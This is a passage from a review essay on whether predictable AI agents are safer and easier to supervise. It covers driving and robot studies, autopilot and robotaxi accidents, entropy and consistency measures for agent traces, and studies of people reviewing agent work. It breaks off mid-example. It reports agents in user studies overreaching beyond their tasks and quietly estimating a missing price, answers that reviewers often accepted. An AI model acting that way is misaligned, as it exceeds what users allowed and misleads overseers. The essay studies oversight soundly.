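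The paper does not give the time limit for an episode. EnvPool, a software library that includes the same driving tasks, limits episodes to 40 steps on the standard highway and 30 in a faster version. The predictable agent's average of 29.6 steps, with a standard deviation of 2.6, fits the faster version. With a limit of 40, nearly all its episodes would have had to end in a crash at around the 30th step.

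If episodes were limited to 30 steps and crashes were equally likely at any point, each crash would shorten an episode by about 15 steps. The ordinary agent's episodes fell 5.6 steps short on average, which suggests it crashed in about 37% of them. The predictable agent's fell 0.4 steps short, which suggests about 3%. A third agent, trained with an older algorithm, DQN, drove fastest, at 6.51, and by the same estimate crashed in about 61%. These estimates are rough, but the gaps between them are too large to depend much on the exact assumptions.

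Predictability training probably made highway driving safer, at least in this simulator, and the likely reason is that the agent drove more cautiously. Under the default reward, a car that earns nothing for speed receives between 0.67 and 0.73 per step, depending on its lane. The predictable agent averaged 0.71, so it seems to have earned no reward for speed. An ordinary agent with a low speed limit might have crashed just as rarely, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not test one.

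The other cars could not have benefited from the agent's predictability either. By default they are programs that adjust their speed to the distance and speed of the car ahead, and they do not learn an agent's habits or predict its actions. The experiment can show that an entropy penalty makes an agent drive more cautiously, but not that people can more easily avoid a predictable car.

The roundabout results are harder to interpret. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.envs.roundabout_env*, these episodes also end only with a crash or at the time limit. The default limit is 11 seconds, with one decision per second, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues report averages of 22 to 33 steps, so they must have used other settings.

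The spread of episode lengths gives a minimum estimate of how many episodes ended early. The predictable agent's episodes averaged 22 steps with a standard deviation of almost 18, so many were very short and many others very long. Spreads as large as those reported are possible only if the episode limit was at least 38 steps. In that case, at least 45% of the predictable agent's episodes and at least 16% of the ordinary agent's ended early, presumably in a crash. The predictable agent's episodes were also about a third shorter on average than the ordinary agent's, and its reward was more than 40% lower.

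An early crash can also make an agent look more predictable, because a car that crashes on the way into the roundabout never reaches the steps that would have raised its average uncertainty. Anyone who uses the entropy rate as a sign of safety would have to count crashes separately. That would be fairly easy here, because Jarne Ornia and colleagues have published the trained agents behind all their results, so others could rerun them.

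### Smoother robots that fail less often

Smoothness has a similar problem, although the results look more favourable. In *Hermite Curves as Trajectory Priors for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lv, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied robot models that turn camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movements at a time. The joins between series can be abrupt. They added a training objective that encourages each series to follow a smooth curve, defined by the position and velocity at the ends of its segments.

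On LIBERO, a simulated set of manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 95.9% to 98.7% and median jerk fell by 11%. On four real-robot tasks, successes rose from 38 of 60 attempts to 54. Most of the gain came in the middle stage, where the robot had to place or fold something precisely.

Lv and colleagues also varied the strength of the objective and the type of curve. Across the eleven versions for which they give both figures, smoother versions generally succeeded more often (the correlation between median jerk and success is −0.74). But the version with a single curve segment was slightly smoother than the original model and succeeded less often, in 93.7% of attempts. A version with four segments was 5% smoother than the original and no more successful. The single segment was probably too simple for the movements the tasks required, so the added smoothness reduced accuracy.

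The robot's success also depended on how it was made smooth. A second version built the curve into the robot's output, with corrections added on top, instead of using it only in training. It succeeded in 97.7% of attempts on LIBERO, better than the original model but worse than the training-only version. When the researchers changed the lighting, camera position and other conditions, it succeeded in 85.0% of attempts, against 85.7% for the original model and 90.9% for the training-only version. Lv and colleagues conclude that smoothness helps mainly by guiding what the model learns. If smooth movement itself prevented failures, building it into the output should have worked at least as well.

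Comparing successful and failed runs by the same robot would be even weaker evidence. A robot that misses a cup and tries again makes extra starts and stops, so the failure causes the jerk. An awkwardly placed object can cause both hesitant movement and a failed grasp. Failed runs may also last longer, because the robot keeps trying until time runs out. To find out whether jerk contributes to failure, researchers would have to measure it before anything goes wrong, or randomly vary one robot's smoothness while keeping the rest of its behaviour the same.

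Less random agents may also fail less for reasons unrelated to observers. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* reports that rewarding an agent for randomness makes it more robust but can lead it to fail at tasks that need precise control. An agent trained without that reward could be both easier to predict and better at such tasks, without its predictability causing the better performance.

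A failure in these experiments is not necessarily an accident. A robot that leaves a block on the table has failed without hurting anyone, and one that puts the block in the right place may have knocked into someone's arm on the way.

### Pilots who misread the autopilot

Aircraft autopilots already have much of the regularity that these training methods aim for. Engineers program them by hand, and in a given mode an autopilot responds to the same inputs in the same way. Crews still misread them. Sarter and Woods (1995), in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, trace many of these misreadings to the modes. The same entry can have different effects in different modes, and the system sometimes changes mode without a direct command from the pilot.

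In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, and 87 of the 96 people on board died. Investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one of their main explanations was that the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as 3,300 feet per minute. At approach speed, the angle they wanted corresponds to about 800 feet per minute.

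If that explanation is right, anyone who knew the mode could have predicted the descent, and a crew that mistook the mode would have underestimated the rate of descent by a factor of about four. Measuring smoothness or compressibility would not have revealed the problem, because a steady descent scores well on both.

In 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco, and three of the 307 people on board died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the pilot had unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. It blamed the crew's handling of the descent and poor monitoring of airspeed, and listed the complexity of the automatic systems as a contributing factor.

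Accident reports like these are good evidence that a surprise can contribute to a crash, but they do not show how much it raises the risk. Estimating that would also require knowing how often automation surprises crews who then land safely. Suppose a surprise preceded half of all crashes. If surprises happen on one flight in 20, a flight with a surprise is 19 times as likely to crash as one without. If they happen on one flight in three, it is only twice as likely.

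### Automated cars and the drivers behind them

Pilots train on their autopilots, but people who share a road with an automated car usually have to guess what it will do. The driver behind it has the least time to correct a wrong guess. Suppose two cars travel at 15 metres per second, 15 metres apart, and can brake equally hard. If the first car brakes, the second needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. A driver who expects the braking and reacts in 0.7 seconds needs 10.5 metres and stops in time, while a surprised driver who takes 1.5 seconds needs 22.5 metres and hits the car in front.

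Unpredictable behaviour by robotaxis has probably caused accidents. In December 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into Cruise's robotaxis after reports that they had braked hard and then been hit from behind by other vehicles. Cruise recalled the cars in 2024 to change their software. But hard braking also gives an attentive driver less room to stop, so it is unclear how much surprise contributed to these collisions.

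In early crash reports from California, human drivers running into the back of automated cars were the most common type of crash. A high share of rear-end crashes can result from the cars avoiding other types of crash, although people often take it as a sign that the cars behave unexpectedly. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 30 of which are rear-end crashes. An automated car that is hit from behind just as often but avoids 80% of the other 70 crashes has 44 crashes over the same distance, so the share of rear-end crashes rises from 30% to 68%.

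Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the robotaxi company Waymo, compared crash rates per mile over 56.7 million miles of driving without a human driver with estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The study counted crashes regardless of fault and did not measure whether the other people involved had expected what the car did. The reductions may come from better sight, faster reactions, caution, predictability or all of these.

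Another comparison, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, takes account of fault by using liability claims. Over 25.3 million miles, it found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than with human drivers. But liability is the wrong measure for studying predictability, because when a car brakes without an obvious reason and another hits it from behind, insurers usually hold the second driver responsible. The automated car's claims are therefore likely to omit most of the crashes that unexpected behaviour would cause.

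Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. The reports do not include miles driven, so they give no crash rate. They also have no field for what the other driver expected the automated car to do. Neither these reports nor Waymo's two comparisons can therefore separate the effect of unexpected behaviour from the effects of exposure and the other driver's fault.

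### What a study of accidents would have to measure

A convincing study would need at least three versions of the same agent: an ordinary one, one trained to be predictable, and an ordinary one restricted to the speeds and distances that the predictable one keeps. If the predictable and restricted versions had equally few accidents, caution would be enough to explain the improvement. If the predictable version had fewer, predictability might have helped.

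A study of whether predictable behaviour reduces accidents would need real people around the agent. Researchers would have to ask some of them to forecast what it will do next, for example by pausing a driving simulator just before the agent turns or brakes. They could then check, in order, whether people forecast the predictable version better, react to it sooner and crash less. If crashes fell but forecasts did not improve, something other than predictability would be responsible. The study would also need to record every crash, whoever was at fault, along with the distance driven and how closely others were following.

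Because accidents are rare, testing whether predictable behaviour reduces them is expensive on real roads. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version of a driving system halves the crash rate, researchers would need about 49 crashes with the worse version and 25 with the better one. If the worse version crashes once per 100,000 miles, that takes about 5 million miles for each version. In a driving simulator, researchers can make dangerous situations far more common, but participants know that they cannot get hurt and may take more risks. Researchers could also count near misses, which are more frequent than crashes, if they first established that versions with fewer near misses also have fewer crashes.

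## Do the measures work for language-model agents that use tools?

Many learned agents don't move anything. A language-model agent, for example, uses a text-generating model to choose a step, such as searching the web, editing a file or running a command. It then reads the result and chooses the next step. People supervise these agents mainly by reading a trace, a record of the steps that often includes the agent's own comments.

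Smoothness has no direct meaning here because there is no natural distance between a search and a file edit. An engineer could number the tools and compute the mean change between consecutive calls, but the result would depend on the numbering. An agent that alternates between two tools would score 1 if they were numbered 1 and 2, and 9 if they were numbered 1 and 10.

Engineers can still compute repetition, the entropy of tool choice and agreement between runs, because these measures need only a list of labels. But they have to decide what counts as the same action, and that choice matters as much as the rounding of a robot's commands. If they label each action with the tool's name, deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database count as the same action. If they use the full text of the command, almost every step is unique, and a trace of 64 different commands has an entropy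 of 6 bits whichever agent produced it. Repetition can also be a bad sign, since an agent stuck running the same failing command produces a very compressible trace.

### Entropy of agent traces

Arigbabu (2026), in *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior*, proposes five numbers for monitoring agents. Action entropy is the entropy of single actions, applied to types of step, and tool entropy is the same for tools alone. Trajectory entropy treats each complete run as one item, so it depends on the share of runs that follow each path from start to finish. Outcome entropy does the same with the results of the runs. The fifth number, information gain, is the fall in the agent's uncertainty about the answer once it has gathered evidence:

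$$IG = H_{\text{before}} - H_{\text{after}}$$

An agent that starts with four equally likely explanations for a software fault and ends up certain of one has gained 2 bits, even if that explanation is wrong. Most agents do not report such probabilities, so Arigbabu treats this measure as optional.

The first test used 72 artificial traces, from four types of agent that each did six tasks three times.

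| Type of agent | Success rate | Steps per run | Action entropy (bits) | Trajectory entropy (bits) | Tool entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 39% | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Searches | 72% | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.53 | 0 |
| Searches and runs code | 61% | 4.1 | 2.25 | 1.89 | 0.72 |
| Plans, then executes | 78% | 4.9 | 2.80 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

The agent that answers directly takes the same two steps every time, so it is the easiest to forecast, but it succeeds least often. Because the traces are artificial, this result can't show that rigid agents fail more, but it illustrates why Arigbabu does not want anyone to read the numbers as grades.

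Trajectory entropy in this table also mixes variation between tasks with variation between runs of the same task. Three runs of one task have an entropy of at most 1.58 bits, when all three differ. Two of the agents score higher, so the calculation must pool runs of different tasks. An agent that always used the same sequence of actions for a given task, but a different one for each of the six tasks, would score 2.58 bits, although anyone who had seen it do a task once could predict its next attempt at that task exactly.

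The second test used real agents that draw up study plans. Arigbabu built one with each of two agent frameworks, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit, and gave both the same three requests. All six runs succeeded, and their traces all had the same five steps. Trajectory entropy was therefore zero, while action entropy was 2.32 bits, the highest possible value for five types of step. Trajectory entropy is the relevant measure for someone who wants to know what comes next. Arigbabu attributes the identical results to the software converting both sets of traces into a common format, which may hide differences between the agents. Neither test involved human observers.

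Arigbabu suggests using the measures for alerts, for example when an agent that normally relies on one search tool starts to use others. If the search tool's share of calls falls from 99% to 90% and one other tool gets the rest, tool entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. An engineer would then have to read the traces to learn whether the change is a fault. If the agent kept using the search tool but began to search for the wrong things, tool entropy would not change.

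### Agreement between repeated runs

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton (2026) measured regularity by having agents repeat each task five times. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Where the model allowed it, they turned off random sampling, so that any remaining differences between runs came from sources such as rounding and server load.

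Their formula for outcome consistency is equivalent to

$$1 - \frac{4}{T}\sum_{t}\hat p_t\,(1 - \hat p_t)$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat p_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task $t$. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so the measure rewards an agent that always fails at the same tasks. With only five runs, an agent whose every result was a coin toss would average 0.2 rather than zero.

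Two other scores compare the actions an agent took in two runs. The first compares how often each type of action occurs and ignores the order. The second counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, and divides by the length of the longer one. Suppose an agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. The first score is 1, because both runs contain the same actions. The second is 0.5, because the first two of the four steps need replacing.

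Outcome consistency was low for all the models. The agents scored substantially higher for consistency in their choice of actions than in the order of those actions, a pattern Rabanser and colleagues call "what but not when". By their formulas, the score for choice can never be lower than the score for order, because any difference in how often actions occur also requires edits to turn one sequence into the other. So only the size of the gap is informative. It suggests that a supervisor who has watched an agent do a task could list the actions it will use next time but would often be wrong about the next step. The study did not ask people to make such forecasts.

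Across 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have several ways to solve a task. They also say that varied paths may be welcome in open-ended creative work, where users could leave consistency out of the score.

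### An agent that knows when it is likely to fail

Rabanser and colleagues also score agents for "predictability", but by this they mean that an agent can tell when it is likely to fail. After each task they ask the agent how confident it is, and compute

$$P = 1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. An agent that always states 80% and succeeds in 80% of tasks scores 0.84. Its confidence is accurate on average, but it doesn't help a supervisor find the failures, because it is the same for every task. An agent that states 100% whenever it succeeds and 0% whenever it fails scores 1.

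On average, confidence matched success noticeably better in recent models than in older ones. Newer models were also generally better at separating successes from failures on the airline tasks, but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones.

This kind of predictability could let a supervisor check only the tasks the agent was unsure about. But the agent states its confidence after its last action, so the supervisor can't use it to foresee any of the steps. An agent could have a perfect score and still take a different, surprising route every time. The researchers also keep harm out of the overall reliability score, since an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

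### What people miss when they check an agent's work

When a person must approve an agent's work before it takes effect, as with a coding assistant, Rabanser and colleagues regard that person as a safeguard against unreliable agents. Several studies from 2026 show how well people fill this role.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a youth ticket and estimated one. Only three people noticed this, and none of them got the right answer.

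In the second study, people judged whether a finished answer was correct, using one of three summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked claims to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain part of the gap. The most common reason people gave for accepting a wrong answer was that the process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct".

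The researchers then built the checklist into the trace and compared it with the original display. People correctly judged 77% of answers with the new display and 73% with the old one, which the researchers do not consider a meaningful difference. They found wrong answers faster with the new display, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted, averaging 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 7, perhaps because a row of green ticks is reassuring even when one of them is wrong.

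Programmers checking code have similar trouble. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them but contained a silent defect in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved, and in 34 of these 43 cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

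In 65 of the 71 cases, the agents looked for problems beyond running the required checks, and in 40 they examined something that the task's requirements made risky. This produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, and the agents recognized it in 30 and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects by other means. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not.

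Participants who resolved a defect spent almost twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but were about equally confident. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This looks like complacency after a single success, but the second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. The defects also varied widely in difficulty, with 8% resolved in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

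### How developers supervise agents at work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Twelve of the developers worked at the same company as the researchers, so the habits they describe may not be typical. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing a plan with the agent beforehand, and into reviewing the finished code. They also split work into small tasks, which may have made watching seem unnecessary.

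They relied on shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Many assumed that the agent had followed the agreed plan and that passing tests proved the code was right. They skimmed summaries for anything odd, and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know a programming language or library. During a run, they relied on signs such as an unusually long running time to notice trouble.

An agent's plan is in effect a forecast of its actions, so it could make the agent more predictable to the developer. But she learns whether the forecast was right only by comparing it with what the agent did, and a developer who reads the plan instead of the code skips that comparison.

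One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed. Suppose each agent is wrong on 20% of tasks and they give the same answer when both are wrong. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of tasks and are right in 94% of those. If they fail on the same tasks, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time, so their agreement adds no information. Repeated runs of one agent have the same problem and are even more likely to share mistakes.

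### Approving actions one at a time

Some agents ask for permission before they act, so people don't have to predict what they will do. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested how well people use the chance to approve or refuse an action. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks participants had given the assistant, and seven went beyond those tasks.

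One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a model let some actions through and passed ten to the person, including all seven overreaching ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. The table shows how often people approved the overreaching actions when the assistant asked.

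| Overreaching action | Person decides every time | Model screens first | Person writes rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm a flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 39% | 61% |
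| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The last column leaves out actions that a person's rules had already allowed or banned. If we include them, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in the group with rules, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. After correction for multiple tests, only the difference from the group that decided every time remained significant. Yan recruited some of the people with rules later, without random assignment, but the original random sample gave similar results.

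People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they mostly postponed the decision until the assistant asked. Some approvals may reflect what they wanted, since a call to the airport is harmless and possibly helpful. But in 56 cases the assistant asked about an overreaching action that the same person had earlier said it should never take, and people approved 24 of those requests. People in all three groups felt equally in control.

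Each request described the next action in plain words, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. The participants therefore knew exactly what the agent would do next, but they still approved between 40% and 67% of the requests that went beyond their instructions. To catch these requests, they also had to notice that they had never asked for the action. Nobody's money or messages were at risk, so people might be stricter with their own accounts.

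### A familiar trace and a correct one

None of these studies varied how regular the agent's actions were. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues changed how the trace looked on the screen, Dissanayake and colleagues changed whether the code had a defect and whether the checks exposed it, and Yan changed who made the decision and when. Dhanorkar and colleagues only interviewed people. So the studies don't show whether a supervisor would catch more mistakes when the agent has low trajectory entropy or high run-to-run consistency.

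These cases show why a regular trace may not mean a correct result. The agent that estimated a ticket price visited the website and did the sums much as it would have with the right price, and the code that ignored refunds passed the same checks as correct code. A measure computed from the types of action would probably have rated such runs as normal. People judged runs in much the same way when they accepted an answer because the steps were the ones they would have taken.

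A reasonable-looking trace is evidence of a correct result only if wrong runs look reasonable less often than correct runs do. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time and 95% of its correct runs look reasonable. If 80% of its wrong runs also look reasonable, seeing a reasonable trace raises the chance that the result is correct only from 70% to 73%. If 20% of its wrong runs look reasonable, the chance rises to 92%.

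Training an agent to follow the same steps every time could make departures easier to notice. But if the agent learned to go through those steps whether or not it had found what it needed, wrong runs would look more like correct ones, and the trace would be less useful to its reader. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study did best with the summary that compared the result with the requirements, though they also took longest with it, and some felt lost without the steps.

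### Programs that forecast another model

Researchers can train a program to forecast what agents will do, rather than making agents easier for people to forecast. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland, 2026) does this for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer a question. One version of the forecaster reads a question with the model's reasoning and answer, and estimates how likely the model is to give the same answer if it runs again. Another estimates how much the answer depends on each part of the question.

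The training data need no human labels. Levy and colleagues ran the target model ten times on each question and counted how often the answers matched. If seven of the ten runs gave the same answer, the correct forecast for each of those seven is 67%, because six of the other nine runs agree with it. The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model, and training adjusts the whole copy to produce these numbers.

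The researchers gave the main target model, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3-7B-Think, mathematical word problems, factual claims to check against Wikipedia and logic puzzles. The forecaster's estimates were more accurate than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two much larger models that read the same text and estimated the same quantities. The forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of their estimated computing power. It was also more accurate than they were on a smaller target model, which the researchers tested on two of the three kinds of question.

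The forecaster did worse when Levy and colleagues started from a randomized network instead of a copy, trained only the final part, or removed the reasoning from its input. The reasoning therefore seems to contain information about the model's future behaviour that an ordinary reader misses. Earlier research had shown that such text often leaves out things that influenced the answer, such as a hint from the user. A person who reads an agent's comments to predict its next action may face the same problem, but Levy and colleagues did not compare their forecaster with people.

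The forecaster predicts whether the model will repeat itself, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer should get a high score. A supervisor with limited time could still use the forecaster to choose which answers to check, starting with those it rates least stable. This would catch many errors only if wrong answers tend to be unstable. Rabanser and colleagues found that tool-using agents have low outcome consistency, meaning they often succeed at a task on one run and fail on another, which suggests that their wrong answers are often unstable.

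The same method could in principle train a program to forecast whether a tool-using agent will delete a file or send a message before it finishes. The labels would come from running the agent many times in a test environment and recording what it did. Rare actions would be the hardest to forecast because if an agent does something harmful in one run out of 1,000, ten runs of a task would have only about a 1% chance of including an example.

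## How far can people predict an agent that is more skilled or in a new situation?

Most of the agents whose actions people have predicted in experiments did things the observers could do themselves, such as crossing a maze or reaching for a cup. Supervisors may also have to watch agents that are more skilled than they are, or agents in situations where nobody has seen them before. A more skilled agent's choices are hard to predict, and even a long record of an agent's behaviour can be a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation.

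### Why nobody can foresee every move of a stronger player

A chess player who could forecast every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So a player who is worse than Deep Blue cannot forecast all its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, limits this claim to people without a machine's help and to tasks too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, most adults know the best replies, so no program can surprise them with a better one.

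Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A reader of the entry objected that a person could carry out all of its calculations on paper, but at one position a minute, reproducing one second of its work would take about 380 years.

Under this argument, an observer could still predict most of a more skilled agent's moves, though not all of them. If she is right about 95% of moves and her errors are independent, she predicts all 40 moves of a game correctly only 13% of the time, and one wrong prediction at a critical point may be enough to lose. The argument also applies only if the observer could copy the agent's actions. She may know exactly where a fast robot will run without being able to keep up with it, so an agent whose advantage is speed, strength or a steady hand can be predictable and still outperform her.

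Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* adds that people can often forecast the outcome of a stronger player's moves better than the moves themselves. Deep Blue's programmers did not know where it would move, but they knew it would try to win. The entry compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using the probabilities an observer gave to Deep Blue's moves. If she gave each of 20 legal moves 5%, her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and might well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than she realized and her prospects are worse than she thought, whereas the same move by RandomBlue has probably improved her prospects.

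A supervisor who treats every surprising action as a fault will sometimes interrupt a skilled agent that has found a better action than she has. To interpret a surprising action, she needs to know what the agent is trying to achieve and how reliably it succeeds. In chess, the rules define the goal and past games show a player's skill, but a supervisor of a learned agent may not be sure of its goal or its skill.

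### How often chess programs and people choose the same move

Researchers can use chess to measure how far strong programs differ from people. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) measured how often a program chose the same move as the human player in positions from games on Lichess. It used nine test sets of about 500,000 positions each, one for each band of player ratings from 1100 to 1900.

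Stockfish, a conventional chess program, matched people's moves in 33% to 41% of positions. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched at most 46%. Maia, which has the same network design as Leela but was trained on 12 million human games for each rating band, matched up to 52.9%.

These figures measure how well programs predict people, whereas a supervisor has to predict the program. The rate of agreement is the same in both directions, so if Stockfish chooses a player's move in 41% of positions, a player who expects it to move as she would is right 41% of the time. She might do better by thinking about how a strong program plays, but the study did not test this.

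The researchers also compared the programs with each other. Maia 1100 and Maia 1900 imitate players with those ratings.

| Programs compared | Positions in which they chose the same move |
|---|---|
| Strongest Stockfish and strongest Leela | 47% |
| Maia 1100 and strongest Leela | 57% |
| Maia 1900 and strongest Leela | 63% |
| Maia 1100 and strongest Stockfish | 42% |
| Maia 1900 and strongest Stockfish | 46% |

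The strongest versions of the chess programs Stockfish and Leela choose different moves more than half the time, although both play far better than Maia. So a forecaster as skilled as the agent may still forecast it badly. Maia 1100, which imitates fairly weak players, matches Leela more often than Stockfish does, perhaps because Maia and Leela share a design. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because many positions have several good moves. All the programs forecast people better when one move, such as recapturing a piece, was clearly best.

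Weakening the chess program Stockfish did not make it play more like a person. When it could look only five moves ahead, counting both players' moves, it matched people's choices less often than when it looked 15 ahead (35.4% against 41.1% at best). The stronger version was better at predicting even weak players' moves. An engineer who reduces an agent's skill so that people can follow it may therefore lose performance without making the agent easier to predict.

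Newer models of human play use more information than the position on the board. *Otter* (2026) describes a model that also uses the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock, and claims the best accuracy so far at predicting people's moves. *Chessformer* (2026) presents Maia-3, a successor to Maia that uses both players' ratings. A strong program could use such a model to estimate which moves a particular opponent or partner expects, and then choose among them.

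### What skill an agent loses

The simplest way to be predictable is always to play the move that people would most probably play, as Maia does. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, found that Maia 1100 scored 0% in ordinary games against a version of Leela that plays at a rating of about 3050. (A score counts a win as one and a draw as a half.)

Their main aim was to build strong programs that weak players can work with. They used two team games. In tag team, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong program or its weak partner makes it, so the strong program has to leave positions its partner can handle. In hand and brain, the strong program names a type of piece and the partner chooses a move with it. In the main tests, the weak partner was Maia 1100, and the opposing team was Leela with another Maia 1100.

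The first of the three programs, TREE, searches possible continuations using Maia's predictions. The second, EXP, models the other players and picks the move with the best expected result over the next two turns. The third, ATT, is a version of Leela retrained on 10,000 games between mixed teams. The table gives their scores and, for comparison, the score with Maia in the strong program's place.

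| Strong program | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| EXP | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| ATT | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% (tag-team version) |
| Maia 1100 | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three programs beat Leela's team in both games, although each loses badly to Leela alone. By the standard rating formula, EXP's 14% corresponds to a gap of about 315 rating points, which would put it at roughly the level of a leading grandmaster. TREE's 0.5% corresponds to a gap of about 900 points.

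Hamade and colleagues call an action interpretable if a weaker player can follow it up effectively, which is not the same as being able to forecast it. Their hand-and-brain game comes closer to measuring forecasting, because they recorded how often the strong program and its partner would have chosen the same move. TREE agreed with its partner 60% of the time and Leela 44%. TREE was also the best program at this game, so higher agreement went with better team performance, even though TREE had lost much of its strength in ordinary chess.

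But a partner that makes only the moves a weak player expects cannot correct her mistakes, so agreement alone was not enough. When Maia chose all its own moves, with no strong program to guide it, it scored only 40% against Leela's team.

Some of the programs' success also came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team. A version of EXP that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one that only helped its own partner scored 57.0%. The second figure is more relevant to a supervisor, who gains nothing from an agent's skill at tricking others.

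The benefits depended on the partner. When the researchers replaced Maia with a weakened Stockfish of similar strength, EXP and ATT both scored 44%, worse than Leela's team. With models of 23 individual Lichess players, EXP had a median score of 53.3%. The study used only programs as partners, so it does not show how much real players would gain.

How much skill an agent loses by acting as people expect depends on how bad the expected actions are in each situation. Suppose that in a game of 40 moves, the expected move lowers the agent's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points on 36 moves and by 10 points on the other four. If these losses add up, an agent that departs from expectations only on those four moves avoids 85% of the total loss. Its supervisor would predict 90% of its moves correctly, but the four they failed to predict would be the ones that most affected the result.

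### Why past behaviour may not settle what comes next

A supervisor who cannot work out an agent's best action might still be able to predict its actions from its past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much she can predict this way when the environment changes.

The assumptions favour the observer. The agent has an internal model of causes and effects that correctly predicts what each action does in its training environment. The agent always picks the action with the highest expected benefit. The observer has unlimited records of the situations, actions and results, and knows what the agent counts as a benefit, but she does not see its internal model.

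In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Whether a patient recovers also depends on blood pressure, which is at level 0 or 1. Suppose there are five equally common types of patient, which the observer cannot tell apart, and a second drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to level 1. The table shows who recovers under two possible internal models, A and B.

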